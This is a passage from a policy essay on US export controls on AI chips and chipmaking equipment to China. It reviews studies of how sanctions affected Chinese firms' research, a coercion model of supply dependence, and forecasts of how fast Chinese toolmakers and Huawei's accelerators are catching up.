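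The proposal makes more sense for software than for hardware. Chinese AI companies have a limited number of engineers who can make a model run well on a new chip. If those companies have enough Nvidia chips, they have less reason to assign these engineers to Huawei's Ascend chips. DeepSeek and other labs already choose Nvidia for training when they can get it. A steady supply of Nvidia chips could keep Huawei's software behind for longer.

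Taking orders away from Huawei's factories is much harder. Suppose Chinese companies want 4 million H100-equivalents this year, and Chinese designers can supply 1.1 million. Nvidia could sell another 2.9 million before any domestic chip lacked a buyer. Those sales would more than triple the computing power that China adds this year. Smaller sales would reduce prices and therefore Huawei's profits, but the state can replace lost profits. The proposal would slow China's chip industry most when sales were large enough to close much of the computing-power gap that the controls are meant to protect.

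Beijing can also influence whether China becomes dependent on American chips. It restricted imports of the H20 after Washington allowed them, and it can let companies buy American chips for urgent work while requiring them to use Chinese ones for everything else. Allen answers a similar argument, about sales of chipmaking equipment, by imagining that the United States sold China nuclear submarines. American shipyards would earn more and Chinese ones might lose some orders, but the Chinese navy would use the submarines and its engineers would copy them. The example is deliberately extreme and fits accelerators less well than equipment, because a buyer who takes an accelerator apart still lacks the machines to make one. It still casts doubt on the assumption that chip sales would lead China to stop supporting its own industry.

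Supporters also argue that sales to China pay for American research. CEPA, a Washington think tank, cites a New York Federal Reserve study that linked export controls to a $130 billion loss in American suppliers' market value. Long (2025), in *Decoupling Risks*, estimates that American chip firms would lose about $77 billion in sales in the first year after a complete break with China, which would go well beyond current policy. However, CSIS's *Did U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls Harm Innovation?* reports a study that found no effect of the recent controls on innovation. The revenue argument is also weaker during a worldwide shortage, when Nvidia can sell other customers most of what it withholds from China.

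### What studies of Chinese firms have found

*Export Controls and Innovation in Sanctioned Countries* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) examines a 2007 American rule that restricted exports to China of civilian goods with military uses. A draft covered 77 categories of goods, but the Bureau of Industry and Security dropped 18 before the rule took effect. The researchers could therefore compare Chinese companies that had imported restricted goods with companies that had imported only the dropped ones, before and after 2007.

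Affected companies' imports of the restricted goods from the United States fell 89.5% compared with their earlier average. Their imports of those goods from all countries fell 55.4%, so other foreign suppliers did not fill the gap. The companies' research spending rose 49.1% and their patent applications rose 41.3%. Patents increased both in the restricted technologies and in others, which suggests that companies adapted in several ways and did not just copy what they had lost.

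Chinese suppliers of the restricted goods increased their patent applications in those technologies by 361%. The percentage is large partly because they started from almost nothing. Liu and colleagues put the increase at 0.07 applications per company per year, which implies a rise from about two applications a year per hundred companies to about nine.

These results are good evidence that losing an import can lead to more research, but not that it leads to an adequate substitute. When Liu and colleagues matched each affected company with a similar unaffected one, the rise in patents remained statistically significant, but the rise in research spending did not. They identified suppliers from tax records that began in 2014, so some of the supplier links may not have existed in 2007. The Bureau also considered the goods' military value and whether other countries sold them when it chose which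 to drop, so the choice was not random. Affected companies' sales fell by 3.4% relative to the comparison group, and the researchers leave open whether the new research made companies more productive in the long run.

Cao, de Nicola and colleagues (2024), in *Technological Decoupling?*, found the opposite effect on patents. They compared 182 Chinese firms on the American Entity List with firms in the same sector that had similar patent histories. After a listing, patent applications fell by 9.9%, or 14.0% after adjusting for quality. The whole decline came from firms that had previously worked with American inventors.

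The two findings are compatible. When a company loses access to a component, its engineers can try to solve the problem, but losing research partners leaves it with fewer people to solve problems. Cao and colleagues also found a modest rise in patents among Chinese firms whose technologies the sanctioned fields use, which resembles how suppliers responded in 2007. The October 2022 controls restricted both goods and American expertise, so they may be having both effects.

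Other studies of the Entity List disagree with one another:

- *U.S.–China trade conflicts and R&D investment* finds that the share of resources listed firms put into research rose by 16.58% the next year, partly because of government subsidies, with little or even negative effect on what the research produced.
- Hayakawa and Yang (2025), in *Technology Sanction and Firm R&D*, matched listed firms with similar ones from 2015 to 2022 and found no increase in research spending.
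- Zhang and colleagues (2025) looked at companies on China's stock exchanges from 2017 to 2022 and found that listing raised both patent applications and research spending.

Results this different from overlapping periods probably depend on which firms each study includes and how it chooses the comparison group.

Clayton, Coppola and colleagues (2025), in *Geoeconomic Pressure*, used language models to read what company executives and financial analysts said about trade restrictions. For each document, a model answered about 55 questions, such as whether the company was investing more at home. Chinese technology firms said the controls hurt them. They also reported buying some chips from Samsung and other Asian suppliers, and spending more on research to replace what they had lost. In a later presentation with the same title, coauthor Maggiori (2026) separates the firms' reasons for doing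 more research. Some wanted to build the blocked technology, some to redesign products so they no longer needed it, and some to win customers looking for a Chinese supplier. Unlike customs and patent records, this method captures the reasons companies give for their decisions, but executives may exaggerate their progress to please investors or the government.

Evidence from broader patent data is also mixed. *The Growing Self-Reliance of Chinese Innovation* (2026) finds that by 2025 Chinese patents were more likely to draw on science from China than from any other country, and concludes that restrictions on scientific exchange are becoming less effective. *Sino-US S and T Frictions and Transnational Knowledge Flows* (2025) finds that American patent applications in China fell by 12–40% in restricted fields relative to other fields, which suggests that less American technology is entering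 China.

None of these studies can settle the erosion argument. They compare some Chinese firms with others, so they miss anything that affects both groups, such as a national subsidy program or fear of future controls. If firms not directly affected also increased their research out of fear, the studies would understate the total effect. If the government gives extra subsidies to sanctioned firms, part of the measured effect comes from Chinese policy. The detailed studies of imports and patents mostly cover years before October 2022. Patents are also a poor measure of whether a company can build an accurate lithography machine or raise the yield of its HBM.

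### When a dominant power gains by restraining itself

Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger, whose formula relates a country's power to its share of supply, also ask how a target should defend itself in advance. In their model, a target country first decides how much to support its own industry and whether to restrict the dominant country's product. The dominant country then demands a payment or a political concession and threatens to cut off the target if it refuses. The target accepts only if

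V − T ≥ V₀

where V is what it earns with access to the product, T is the cost of the demand, and V₀ is what it would earn without access. The dominant country will demand as much as it can, so T = V − V₀ and the target is left with V₀. However useful the foreign product is, the target ends up no better off than if it had refused.

Suppose a country earns 100 using a foreign product and would earn 50 if it suddenly lost it. The supplying country can demand up to 50. But the buyer would earn 70 alone if it had built its own industry in advance, so it does better to build one and stop using the foreign product, which leaves the supplying country with nothing. If the supplying country could credibly promise never to demand more than 20, the buyer would keep at least 80 and have no reason to switch, so both sides would gain.

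In the basic version of the model, which describes financial services, the target bans the dominant country's product. Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger call this outcome extreme, but it resembles Beijing's limits on American AI chips. It also complicates the plan to keep China dependent through sales. A target that expects future coercion has reason to refuse even a useful product. Only a believable limit on later demands removes that reason, and a cheaper or better product would not be enough.

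The finding fits controls that the United States uses as bargaining chips. Withholding design software and then releasing it in return for rare earths shows China that the United States may bargain with other supplies too. Frequent reversals make the problem worse because companies cannot tell which promises will last. In their article for a general audience, Clayton and colleagues recommend reserving coercion for "clear and limited purposes".

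A policy of denial differs from a threat because China cannot avoid it by agreeing to something. The controls on EUV machines are meant to keep China from having them. A promise to limit demands would not preserve China's trust in the supply, because there is none. The United States could reduce China's incentive to build its own machines by relaxing the controls, but that would defeat their purpose. Under a policy of denial, the allies accept that China will try to replace the machines and rely on how long that takes.

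China has less reason to replace foreign machines for making older chips if it believes the allies will keep selling them. A narrow and stable set of controls might therefore slow China's efforts to replace those machines while still blocking sales of advanced ones. But a promise to keep selling the older machines would be hard to make believable now, because American controls have expanded repeatedly since 2018 and machines for older chips can often help make newer ones.

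### The speed of erosion and of the frontier

Even in deposition, one of their fastest-growing markets, Chinese toolmakers are years from replacing foreign suppliers. Allen found that Chinese firms made 3.2% of the world's chipmaking equipment in 2023 and 9.6% of the equipment that customers in China bought. If they sold almost everything at home, China accounted for about a third of world demand. Chinese deposition firms would therefore need roughly a third of the world market to supply the whole country. They had 9.8% in 2025 and gained 2.4 points that year. At that pace it would take them about ten years:

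(33.3 − 9.8) / 2.4 ≈ 10

Growth could speed up, and China would not need to replace every foreign machine to make enough AI chips. But in lithography, at 0.2%, that growth has barely started.

Epoch AI's estimates imply that Huawei's potential accelerator output using only Chinese HBM will nearly triple each year from 2026 to 2028, while Nvidia's output will slightly more than double each year. Nvidia's lead would therefore halve over those two years, to about 100-fold. If it kept halving every two years, it would fall to tenfold in about 2035 and disappear in the early 2040s. Two forecasts are a weak basis for a trend that long, but they show how a supplier can grow faster than its rival and still be far behind for a decade.

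Del Sozzo and colleagues are more doubtful that controls can preserve a gap. They note that export controls have rarely stopped a technology from spreading in the long run, and that DeepSeek used better engineering to make up for the weaker communication links in its Nvidia chips. They expect investment at the frontier to protect a lead better than restrictions can. They are probably right about the long run, but the controls may still be worthwhile. Suppose China would have found adequate substitutes in 2040 without controls and will find them in 2035 with them. The allies would have limited China's supply from 2022 to 2035 but lost the leverage they could have had from 2035 to 2040. Whether a government should accept that trade depends on whether it thinks the next few years of AI matter most or expects to need the leverage more in 2037.

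The outcome also depends on whether the allies keep advancing. In Epoch AI's optimistic scenario for China, Huawei makes 12–18 million H100-equivalents in 2030. If Nvidia's output keeps growing at its forecast rate until then, Nvidia will still make around 24 to 36 times as much. If its output stops growing after 2028, because AI spending falls or data centers run out of electricity, it will make only six to eight times as much.
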